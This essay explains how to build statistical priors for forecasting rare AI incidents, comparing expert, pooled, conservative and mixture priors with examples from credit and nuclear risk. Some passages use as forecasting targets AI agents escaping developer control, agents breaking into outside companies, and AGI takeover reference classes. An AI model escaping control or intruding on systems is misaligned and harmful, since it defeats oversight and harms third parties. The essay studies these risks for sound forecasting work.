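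The remaining reason to trust a forecaster's judgment is past success. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and rare events provide too few outcomes to show skill. To illustrate the problem, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, and so can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be reliably ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion on the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

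They add that bias may push the estimates up. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging the estimates doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. They call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" when there is no evidence to correct the forecasts.

The argument about reference classes and theory is strong for extinction. The figure of a hundred million questions is less general, because it comes from a thought experiment in which the two forecasters answer different questions and 99% of the questions concern events likelier than 1%. If both answered the same questions, they would need on the order of 100,000. If all those questions also concerned independent events with true probabilities below 1%, little more than 1,000 would be enough. Even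 that many is impossible for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

Later results have also weakened their claim that anyone who uses these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because forecasters trained to weigh evidence do better than domain experts. The two groups did equally well on the tournament's resolved questions, and the superforecasters did worse on those about AI progress. This doesn't show that the experts' extinction estimates are better, since someone can be right about benchmarks and wrong about what follows from them.

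The most common reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a company could spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. If the company cares only about expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying when the yearly chance of the disaster is above one in 10,000. A company that declines is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody there has written down a number. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* makes the related complaint that many AI researchers seem to assume things will go well by default until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise.

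This reply shows that decision-makers need some view of the probability, but it doesn't make an expert's estimate accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible when such policies exist. But as one reader replied, the policies should also work if the risk is high, and deciding how high the range should go requires the same kind of judgment.

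In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, gives a more practical defence of stating probabilities. She argues that stated probabilities let others see who has been right about AI progress, unlike vague warnings and reassurances, and can be used alongside scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They object to using extinction forecasts in public policy, but think that forecasts may help companies and that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile. Narayanan is also one of the researchers behind LEAP.

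Near-term events could also provide evidence about extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the responses into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their own view. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites. The most informative concerned AI causing many deaths and governments responding badly.

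That helps in choosing what to watch, but it only partly answers the objection. Even the best question provided 6.3% of the information a perfect indicator would. These were also predictions of how people would change their minds, and few people changed their minds during the tournament.

### Extinction and incidents that recur

The objection is much weaker for harms that happen repeatedly. For example, the FBI publishes reported cybercrime losses every year. They came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The experts also gave forecasts for 2028 and 2031. Comparing these forecasts with the FBI's figures will show within a few years who was roughly right, but not how much of the loss AI caused.

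Forecasts of rare incidents can also yield a useful number of outcomes if the forecaster splits them into narrower questions. Asking each month whether each of 20 developers will have a particular kind of security breach gives 240 outcomes a year, and more than 1,000 in five years. The outcomes would not be fully independent, but they might be enough to show whether an expert systematically exaggerates small risks.

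An event that kills 50 people lies between these cases and extinction. It could happen more than once, but LEAP's rate implies only one about every 30 years. Suppose someone else thinks the rate is 0.01 a year instead of 0.031. Seeing no event by the end of 2031 would be only 1.12 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Seeing an event by then would be nearly three times as likely under the higher rate, which is still modest evidence. Nobody will be able to validate this forecast soon, so the case for using it as a prior has to depend on how similar the problem is to others where expert priors have worked.

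### Five conditions for borrowing from credit and nuclear data

An expert prior was useful in the loan and reactor examples only under certain conditions. AI incidents meet those conditions less well than loans do, and in most respects less well than reactors do.

| Condition | Bank loans | Reactor accidents | Serious AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly stable rate | Over many years, with large swings between them | Probably falling, by a disputed amount | No |
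| Known exposure | Yes | Yes | Mostly known only to companies |
| Experts who get feedback | Yes | On parts, but rarely on meltdowns | On capabilities and minor incidents |
| Comparable past cases | Many | Some, with different designs | Some for misuse, few for loss of control |
| Nearly independent events | No, because of recessions | Not at the same site | No, because systems share models |

**A roughly stable rate** is a doubtful assumption for AI incidents. AI's abilities and use are both growing quickly, and the LEAP forecasts imply a rising rate. Forecasters should therefore centre the prior on an estimate for the period being forecast, because a historical average will probably be too low. They should also give old exposure less weight than new, which limits how strong a prior from past data can be. Assuming a stable rate causes larger errors over longer horizons. If the true rate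 rises by 50% a year, a forecast that holds it at today's level will be too low by a factor of 1.2 over one year and 3.3 over five.

Safeguards could instead lower the rate of incidents. Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress, which is a reason to expect more capable AI, but they still have to judge whether safeguards will keep up.

**Known exposure.** Outsiders don't know how many hours AI agents run, so it is safer to centre the prior on incidents per calendar year, as LEAP does, and widen it to cover the uncertainty about use. The prior is usable only as far ahead as anyone can forecast that use. Superforecasters' revenue estimate for the end of 2026 was already too low by July, which suggests that forecasting use even a year ahead is difficult.

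AI experts learn quickly whether they were right about benchmarks, but they have had almost no feedback on disasters. Reactor engineers were in much the same position, and their main accident estimate was far too low when applied to reactors worldwide. Multiplying AI experts' harm estimates by some factor to match the nuclear error would be a mistake, because we don't know whether their estimates are too low or too high. AI experts have underestimated progress, which suggests that their estimates are too low, but worried people are more likely to enter the field, which suggests the opposite. There are no outcomes to show which bias is larger.

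Lack of feedback is a better reason to weaken the prior than to move its centre. The spread of answers in the Persuasion Tournament suggests how weak it might have to be. If each AI expert there is equally likely to be right, a Gamma distribution with shape parameter a of about 0.3 fits their median and quartiles for extinction well. Their combined opinion then counts for about a third of one event, less than the half an event in the Jeffreys prior. If experts disagreed that much about a survivable incident, one occurrence soon afterwards would roughly quadruple the estimated rate. It would be unwise to rely on a prior this weak far beyond the next few incidents or years, because new evidence may have replaced most of it by then. A prior as confident as the loan expert's would need much better evidence behind it.

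**Comparable past cases.** The priors that worked for mortgages came from other mortgages. Fraud and hacking have long records from before AI, so a forecaster can start from those and estimate how much AI adds. There is no such record of autonomous agents escaping their developers' control, so the forecaster should try several reference classes and let the prior cover all of them. Choosing only one would make the prior look more certain than it is.

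Suppose one reference class suggests 0.01 incidents a year and another suggests 0.1, and both seem equally suitable. The average is 0.055. After five years without an incident, the higher rate still has a 39% probability, down from 50%, so those years do little to settle which class is right. One incident in those five years would raise it to 86%. Each class is also usable only while AI systems cause harm in the same way as in its cases. A rate based on criminals who use chatbots for advice will not hold once agents can carry out the crimes themselves.

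**Nearly independent events.** Thousands of companies may use the same few models, so one flaw can cause incidents in many places at once, as a recession causes many defaults. This can lower the chance of having any incidents in a year without changing the expected number. If a forecaster expects ten independent incidents a year, a year with none is almost impossible. If the ten come in outbreaks averaging five incidents each, the forecaster expects two outbreaks a year, and the chance of a year with none is 14%. The prior should therefore be centred on the rate of outbreaks, and its strength should depend on the number of past outbreaks, however many agents or companies each one involved.

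Shared shocks also affect how far ahead a prior is useful. For bank loans, a good prior helped more over a decade than over a single year. AI forecasters get less of that benefit because the incident rate may change completely before good and bad years average out. Nguyen's default forecasts also ranked firms much less accurately three years ahead than one year ahead. An expert prior for AI incidents is probably most useful over one to three years, provided the forecaster revises it as the technology changes. LEAP's 62% forecast for 2050 depends much more on what AI will become than on any rate experts could know today.

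## Choosing how much the prior should say

Statisticians in banking, nuclear engineering and medicine have developed several priors that let a forecaster use AI experts' opinions without trusting them completely. These priors differ mainly in how much an expert has to state. This section describes them from least to most informative, then covers a mixture that shifts from a more informative prior towards a less informative one when the data contradict the expert.

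### Non-informative priors

The uniform and Jeffreys priors require no expert input, and they are good enough once a fair number of events have been recorded. After n events, the uniform prior's estimate is (n + 1)/(n + 0.5) times the Jeffreys estimate. This ratio is 2 with no events but only 1.05 with ten, so by then the choice between them hardly matters. Forecasters of common incidents, such as chatbot-assisted fraud, can use either one without consulting experts.

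With a short record, the first event raises the estimate too much under both priors. It multiplies the posterior mean by (a + 1)/a, which triples the Jeffreys estimate, as in the earlier developer-year example, and doubles the uniform prior's. The loan expert's estimate, where a is 6.8, rises by only 15%. Tripling is reasonable for someone who had no idea whether the event could happen, but it is too much for a security specialist who has expected a theft of model weights for years and then sees one.

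The Jeffreys estimate can be too high even before the first incident. Suppose the true rate is 0.01 incidents per developer-year and the record covers ten developer-years. There is a 90% chance that the record contains no incidents. The estimate is then 0.05, which is five times too high and the lowest that a record of that length can give. There is a 9% chance that the record contains one incident, which makes the estimate fifteen times too high.

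### Upper confidence bounds

Another way to handle a record without events is to ask how high the risk could be without making that record surprising. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed this for banks. If the probability of an event is p per trial, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. The 90% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 10%:

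(1 − p)^100 = 0.1

p = 1 − 0.1^(1/100) = 0.0228

If n trials produce no incidents, the upper bound on the probability of an incident per trial is 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n) at confidence level γ. For events over time, the upper bound on the incident rate is −ln(1 − γ)/T, where T is the observation time without an incident. Fifty developer-years without an incident therefore give a 90% upper bound of 0.046 incidents per developer-year.

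Tasche later proved that this method has an implicit prior. When trials are independent, its bounds are exactly the posterior quantiles under a prior with density proportional to 1/(1 − p), which gives slightly more weight to high risks than a uniform prior does. After 100 trials without an event, the posterior is Beta(1, 100), and its 90th percentile is 0.0228, the same as the earlier bound. The extra weight on high risks makes almost no difference, since the posterior mean is 1/101, compared with 1/102 under the uniform prior. Nearly all the caution comes from reporting the 90th percentile instead of the mean.

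Tasche's result also suggests how to choose the confidence level, which Pluto and Tasche leave open. Suppose the cost of an error is proportional to its size, and underestimating the risk costs c times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. The estimate with the lowest expected cost is then the posterior quantile at c/(1 + c). For 100 trials without an event:

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Confidence level | Bound |
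|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.0069 |
| 3 times | 75% | 0.0138 |
| 9 times | 90% | 0.0228 |
| 19 times | 95% | 0.0295 |
| 99 times | 99% | 0.0450 |

Tasche prefers to report the posterior mean, which removes the need to choose a confidence level. With independent defaults, the mean usually falls between the 50% and 75% bounds. The mean suits an insurer who wants the expected number of claims, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release may have good reason to use a bound at a higher level.

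Treating upper bounds as forecasts overstates the risk, especially when people add the bounds up. Suppose a company tests an agent for 20 independent kinds of failure, with 100 trials of each, and sees none. The 20 separate 90% upper bounds add up to 0.46 failures per round of 20 trials, one for each kind of failure. The expected total is 0.20, and the 90% upper bound on the total is only about 0.26, because it is very unlikely that all 20 risks are near their individual bounds.

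A record without events also cannot rule out a risk of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact two-sided version of this method to harmful outputs from language models. When the samples contained no harmful output, the lower bound was zero. Distinguishing a small risk from no risk takes an enormous number of samples.

Pluto and Tasche add one piece of expert knowledge, the ranking of the borrowers. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none have defaulted. Using only grade A's borrowers, the 90% bound for A is 2.28%. But if A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C, the most pessimistic possibility for A is that all three grades are equally risky. The bank can then use all 800 borrowers, which lowers A's bound to 0.29%. The bound for C is 0.76%, because it can use only C's own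 300 borrowers.

AI forecasters could use the same method. Experts who cannot agree on a rate may still agree that an agent without internet access is no more likely to attack outside systems than one with access. Incident-free runs of the riskier agent then count as evidence about the safer one, though not the other way round.

These figures all assume independence. When Pluto and Tasche used a correlation of 12%, the lowest in the Basel II formula for companies, grade C's 90% bound rose from 0.76% to 1.89%, because one good year could explain the absence of defaults.

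### Conservative Bayesian inference

Many experts can defend one statement about a risk but not a whole distribution. An engineer might be 90% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses but have no view on how the remaining 10% is spread. Fitting a Beta distribution to that statement adds beliefs the engineer never expressed, as happened in the contrast-agent example.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior that fits the statement and using the one that gives the worst answer. It came out of work on safety-critical software. In the early 1990s, nuclear experts could not agree that the software protecting Britain's Sizewell B reactor would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because the reactor had a second, simpler protection system. *Toward a Formalism for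 Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an informal argument used in such cases, that if an expert is very confident in a strong claim, it seems safe to treat a much weaker claim as certain.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with that judgment, there is a 99% chance that the failure probability is exactly one in 100,000 and a 1% chance that the software always fails. The expected failure probability is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 0.01, which is about ten times as high as one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Bishop and colleagues call this kind of conservatism "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of operation without failure.

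Such evidence helps quickly, because it rules out the worst possibilities. Take the engineer who is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001. After n trials without a failure, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.001 and 10% at some higher value q. The posterior mean is

(0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × q × (1 − q)^n) / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × (1 − q)^n)

and the forecaster tries different values of q to find the one that makes this largest. If q is close to one, even a few clean trials make it incredible. If q is close to 0.001, it does little harm. For 100 trials the worst value is about 0.011, which gives a failure probability of 0.0014.

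| Trials without a failure | Worst-case estimate | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

After 100 trials, one modest statement from the engineer, even on its most pessimistic reading, gives an estimate less than a third of the one from the Jeffreys prior. By 1,000 trials, this advantage is gone. The worst-case estimate can never fall below 0.001, because the engineer gave no reason to think the true value is lower.

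A single failure raises the method's worst-case estimate of the failure probability to 1, even if the software has worked a million times. The engineer's statement allows a 90% chance that the software is perfect. A failure rules that out and leaves only the 10% of doubt, which could all lie near certain failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove the equivalent result for the chance of operating without failure in future. They argue that a worst case this bad is not excessive, because it shows how little the assessor's evidence rules out. This describes the logic fairly, but a forecast of certain failure is useless to anyone who has to act on it.

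Their remedy is to also ask the expert for the probability that the risk is above some very small value, one at which the software would be very reliable but not perfect. Even then, the method requires a lot of testing. In one of their examples, the aim is to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. With a uniform prior, that takes 4,602 demands without a failure. With three probabilities taken from the same uniform prior and the worst case assumed for everything else, it takes 46,861. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

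Conservative inference can require more or less evidence than the standard calculation, depending on the prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The standard calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles. Conservative inference requires 69 million if engineers are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans, and 476 million if they are only 10% confident.

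So the answer depends heavily on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Language models rarely have anything comparable, so 90% confidence is much harder to defend for them. Deaths also steeply increase the number of miles required. Supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles with the conservative method and about 950 million with the Jeffreys prior.

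A different form of partial belief may suit harms that current AI cannot cause at all. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, consider an expert who has confidence θ that a catastrophic failure is impossible. After n trials without one, the expected probability of failure is at most

(1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1)) × (n/(n + 1))^n

If an expert is 90% confident that a model cannot escape its developer's control, and 100 independent trials pass without an escape, the probability of an escape in the next trial is at most 0.0004. If the expert is only 50% confident, the bound is 0.0037. The expert needs to reassess this confidence whenever a more capable model appears, because the reasons for thinking that one model cannot escape may not apply to the next.

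The worst-case prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate does not give the lowest confidence that the rate is under some limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces optimistic answers, so a forecaster who wants both figures has to find a separate worst-case prior for each.

### Pooled data and reference classes

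A forecaster can take a rate from similar cases instead of asking an expert for one. Nuclear engineers do this routinely for parts such as pumps and valves. Swiss regulations require each plant to start from industry-wide failure rates and update them with its own records. Ayoub, Ariu and Nusbaumer, in *Improved Bayesian Update Method for Components Failure Rates*, describe how the Leibstadt plant does so, using databases from several countries.

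In one example, the industry prior is a Gamma distribution with a shape of 1.75 and a strength of 565,000 hours, which gives a mean of 3.1 failures per million hours. The plant's own record has ten failures in 1.63 million hours, or 6.1 per million. Adding the shape to the plant's failures and the strength to its hours gives 11.75 failures in about 2.2 million hours. The updated rate is therefore 5.35 per million, with about a quarter of the weight on the prior.

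Ayoub and colleagues' software also checks whether the plant resembles the rest of the industry. It warns the analyst if the updated mean falls outside the prior's 5th-to-95th percentile range. The example above passes. In another example, chosen to be extreme, the industry mean is 0.137 failures per million hours and the plant has nine failures in 4.34 million hours. The updated mean is 1.28, more than three times the prior's 95th percentile. An analyst who gets that warning should find out what is different about the plant before using the number.

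The strength of a pooled prior should depend on how much the cases differ. Suppose a group of AI products has had five incidents in 1,000 product-years. Using Gamma(5, 1000) as the prior for a new product assumes that every product has the same incident rate. If rates vary, the new product's rate is much less certain than the group's average.

Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* gives a rule for converting such variation into a Gamma prior. Industry databases usually describe the spread of failure rates by the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The Gamma distribution's shape parameter a is roughly 2.71 divided by the square of this ratio's natural logarithm, or somewhat more when the ratio is large. If the ratio for the AI products is 3, a is about 2.2, and keeping the mean at 0.005 gives Gamma(2.2, 440). Three incidents in the new product's first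 50 product-years would then raise the estimate to 0.0106, compared with 0.0076 under Gamma(5, 1000).

If the ratio is 10, a is between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the Jeffreys value. Pooled data that varied this much would still help locate the rate, but a first incident would move the estimate almost as much as it does under the Jeffreys prior. Five incidents are too few to tell whether the ratio is 3 or 10, so experts would have to judge that as well.

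Pumps have close relatives in other plants. Superhuman AI does not, and forecasters have to look further away for comparisons. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that exceeds human ability. These are some of the resulting 50-year figures:

| Reference class | What the percentage measures | Range | Weighted average |
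|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species, including humans | Other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Products with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Asteroids, bioterrorism and other alleged threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

Each reference class has strengths and weaknesses. Many arguments about AGI concern the effects of superior intelligence in general, so the arrival of humans is a natural comparison. But species die out for biological reasons, such as hunting and loss of habitat, that may have no parallel in AI. Asteroids are a poor match because they do not pursue goals. Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how the classes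 are combined.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low figure. The second point is persuasive. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction needs to rely heavily on the comparison with what humans did to other animals, which others can then dispute directly.

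The exercise is a weak source of numbers, though, because its figures for inventions mostly reflect a non-informative prior rather than historical evidence. No invention has caused human extinction, so these figures come from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and a count of inventions. The lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to about 81 harmless inventions, and the highest, 6.3%, to about seven. Freitas-Groff counted both individual inventions and broad categories of them, which probably explains the tenfold difference. A uniform prior would have nearly doubled both figures.

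The takeover estimates have a different problem, which is that they mix shares with probabilities. Freitas-Groff's priors for AGI's control over the resources humans now have range from 5% to 60%. They draw on figures such as the fraction of land that humans use, which is a share, and the chance that a major invention transforms society, which is a probability. A forecaster cannot convert these figures into an incident rate, because a 20% share of resources is not a 20% chance of a takeover.

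For events this unfamiliar, the spread between reference classes indicates how weak the prior should be more reliably than their average indicates where to centre it.

### A full expert prior

A full expert prior requires the most from the expert, who has to give both a central estimate and a measure of uncertainty, as Kiefer's loan expert did. But it can provide a sensible forecast from the first day, and one early incident doesn't change it drastically. It works best when the expert has often seen how similar estimates turned out.

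Its typical failure is to keep the forecast near a mistaken estimate for too long, as with the loan expert's prior. Suppose an expert's prior is Gamma(5, 100), with a mean of 0.05 events per unit of exposure, and three events occur in the first 10 units. The posterior is Gamma(8, 110), with a mean of 0.073, although the observed rate is 0.3. Under this prior, the chance of three or more events was only 2%, but the updating rule doesn't give the prior less weight when the data conflict with it.

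### A mixture of expert and vague priors

In a mixture prior, the forecaster puts some of the probability on the expert's prior and the rest on a vague one. As data come in, weight moves towards whichever part predicted them better. Statisticians use mixture priors in medical trials to borrow results from earlier patients without relying on them completely. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) studies how to set up these priors.

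Suppose the forecaster puts 80% on the expert's Gamma(5, 100) and 20% on the vague Gamma(0.5, 5). In the words of *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026), a weight of 0.2 on the vague part corresponds to "a 20% chance of prior-data conflict". The probability of n events in exposure T under a Gamma(a, b) prior is

Γ(a + n)/(Γ(a) × n!) × (b/(b + T))^a × (T/(b + T))^n

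where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For three events in 10 units, this is 0.0163 under the expert's prior and 0.0535 under the vague one. The vague part's new weight is its share of the total:

0.2 × 0.0535 / (0.2 × 0.0535 + 0.8 × 0.0163) = 0.45

Each part also updates in the usual way, to a mean of 8/110 = 0.073 for the expert's prior and 3.5/15 = 0.233 for the vague prior. The mean of the mixture is 0.55 × 0.073 + 0.45 × 0.233, or about 0.145, twice the mean from the expert's prior alone. The chance of at least one more event in the next 10 units is 65%, compared with 50% under the expert's prior alone.

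The mixture reacts strongly only when the data disagree with the expert:

| Events in 10 units | Weight on the vague part | Mean rate, mixture | Mean rate, expert prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.145 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.341 | 0.091 |

The forecast stays close to the expert's when there have been no events or one, but the expert has almost no influence after five. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the same behaviour in general terms, with the vague part's weight approaching 1 when the conflict is severe.

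It is easy to make the vague part too vague. Suppose the forecaster tries to be even more open-minded by using Gamma(0.5, 0.005). This prior has a mean of 100 events per unit and spreads its probability over such a wide range that it gives three events in 10 units a probability of only 0.007. After those three events, its weight falls from 20% to 10%, and the mixture's mean is only 0.099. The safeguard therefore weakens just when the forecaster needs it. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, and Weru and colleagues warn against it.

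For the same reason, the Jeffreys prior for a Poisson rate cannot be the vague part. Its total probability is infinite, so it gives the data no definite probability. This problem does not arise for separate trials, where Weru and colleagues describe the uniform and Jeffreys priors as standard choices.

Raising the starting weight on the vague part from 5% to 50% raises the mean rate after three events from 0.096 to 0.196. Trial designers usually set this weight by asking experts how relevant the earlier data are. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) argues that they should choose it together with the spread of the vague part, because the same weight gives less protection when that part is more spread out. For serious AI incidents, a starting weight of 20% is probably too low, because experts have had so little feedback that it would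 be hard to defend more than even odds that their stated uncertainty is wide enough.

Forecasters should also report the two parts of the mixture separately when their weights are close to even. After three events, the overall mean of 0.145 falls between the means of the two parts, 0.073 and 0.233, and is not close to either. Weru and colleagues found that the posterior can have two separate peaks, which they treat as a sign that the conflict between prior and data is unresolved. They add that no method of borrowing improves results in every case. When the expert is right, a chance run of events will sometimes move a mixture away from the expert's good estimate.

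### Which prior to use

For most serious AI incidents, a mixture prior is the best default, because experts know something useful but nobody knows how far to trust them. The other choices suit more specific situations.

| Events on record | Expertise available | Costlier error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more, roughly independent | Any | Either | Jeffreys prior |
| None or a few | None, or only a ranking of risks | Underestimating | Upper confidence bound, at a level that matches the costs |
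| None | One limit that an expert can justify | Underestimating, by a wide margin | Conservative Bayesian inference |
| None or a few | Records of closely similar systems | Either | Pooled prior, with a spread that reflects how much the systems differ |
| None or a few | Experts who have had regular feedback on the same kind of event | Overestimating, or both equally | Full expert prior |
| None or a few | Informed experts without such feedback | Either | Mixture, with 20 to 50% on a moderately vague part |

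## Questioning experts and combining their answers

Kiefer's loan expert supplied a full prior by answering three questions. A forecaster of serious AI incidents can ask similar questions, but nobody has decades of feedback on them, so one person's answers deserve less trust. The usual remedy is structured elicitation, in which several experts answer the same questions under a fixed procedure and the forecaster combines their answers.

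### Choosing the experts and their evidence

A panel forecasting break-ins at outside companies by a developer's own AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face, would miss relevant evidence if it included only engineers who run agents or only security staff at likely targets. The engineers see misbehaviour that never becomes public, while the security staff have a better idea of how many intrusions go unnoticed. Jackson and colleagues report from their workshop that few people have deep knowledge of both AI and the field where the harm occurs, so most panels will have to combine people who know one or the other. The workshop did not settle whether superforecasters can stand in for specialists on technical questions.

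Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call the resulting distortion motivational bias in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a guide for health-care decisions. An employee of an AI company may prefer a low rate, and a safety campaigner a high one. Excluding both groups would remove many well-informed people, so it is better to record each expert's interests and check how much the forecast changes when those with a stake are left out.

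All the experts should then read the same evidence file. It should contain the definition of the event, the known incidents, the exposure over which they occurred, and the rates of similar harms that don't involve AI. Written counts help counter availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After months of headlines about Hugging Face, an expert who relied on memory could easily overstate the rate. The file should leave out other people's forecasts to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers.

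The file also needs a closing date, and only evidence from after that date should update the prior. If the file covers fifty developer-years without an incident, those years have already influenced the experts' answers, so a forecaster who also used them to update the prior would count them twice. This probably happened with Nguyen's "subjective" prior for corporate defaults.

### Asking for the range first

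Few experts can specify the parameters of a Gamma distribution. They can, however, answer a question about counts, such as "Of every 100 developer-years, how many would see this, on average over a long period?" The words "on average" matter because the count in any particular 100 developer-years also depends on luck. Even an expert who knew the average was exactly 4 would need a range of 1 to 7 to be 93% sure of including the count from one set of 100 developer-years. A forecaster who mistook that range for doubt about the average would make the prior much too weak.

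The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) includes a four-part question. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Starting with the extremes keeps the best guess from becoming an anchor. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain the protocol in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*.

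The question also aims to reduce overconfidence, which is well documented. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts on questions with known answers. The experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. If they had been well calibrated, 10% of the true values would have fallen outside their ranges, but the true values clustered at the extremes of their distributions. Experts who choose their own confidence level may still choose an unrealistic one, so the forecaster has to check what their answers imply.

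### Fitting a prior and showing the expert its consequences

Suppose an expert's best guess is 3 incidents per 100 developer-years, and the expert is 80% confident that the rate is between 1 and 8. If the other 20% splits evenly above and below that range, the 10th percentile is 1 and the 90th is 8. A Gamma(2, 50) distribution comes close, with percentiles of 1.1 and 7.8 and a median of 3.4.

The best guess is useful mainly as a check on this curve. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite evidence that experts tend to report the single most likely value. For Gamma(2, 50) that value is 2 and the mean is 4, so a forecaster who mistook the most likely value for the mean would halve the forecast.

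The stated confidence largely determines the prior's strength. For the same range of 1 to 8, a confidence of 60% gives roughly Gamma(1, 21), and a confidence of 90% gives roughly Gamma(3, 80). The forecaster should show the expert what the fitted prior would conclude from future evidence. After another 50 developer-years, the estimated rates per 100 developer-years would be:

| Incidents in those 50 developer-years | 60% confident | 80% confident | 90% confident |
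|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new data | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

An expert who was 80% confident might look at the last row and say that three incidents would raise their estimate to 5.5. If the mean stays at 4, this implies a prior of about Gamma(0.67, 17), which is only a third as strong. The estimate after no incidents is then 1 instead of 2, which the expert must also accept.

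If the expert instead says 10, no Gamma prior with a mean of 4 fits that answer, because the updated estimate always lies between that mean and the observed rate of 6. The expert may believe that incidents come in clusters or that the rate is rising. The forecaster then needs to change the model.

This step is meant to catch beliefs that come from the curve rather than the expert. It would probably have exposed the problem with the contrast-agent prior described earlier.

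### Three ways to run the panel

The best-known protocols differ mainly in what happens after the experts' first answers.

| | Sheffield method (SHELF) | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Alone, with a facilitator | Alone | Alone |
| Discussion | Group meeting, usually in person | Facilitated, starting from the first answers | Optional, and only on general issues |
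| Final answers | One distribution for the whole group | Each expert revises alone | Each expert's own |
| How to combine them | Consensus | Average the distributions, with or without weights | Weight experts by their scores on questions with known answers |

In all three, experts answer alone first, which stops a senior or talkative member from influencing everyone's initial answers. Discussion then brings out misread questions and evidence that only one person knew. The Delphi method, which is older than IDEA and related to it, replaces discussion with anonymous summaries of the group's answers over several rounds.

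In SHELF, a group that still disagrees after discussion describes what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from it. That suits a committee that has to adopt one number. For AI incidents, IDEA is probably better because it keeps the disagreement visible. A single agreed distribution could easily hide disagreement as wide as that among AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament.

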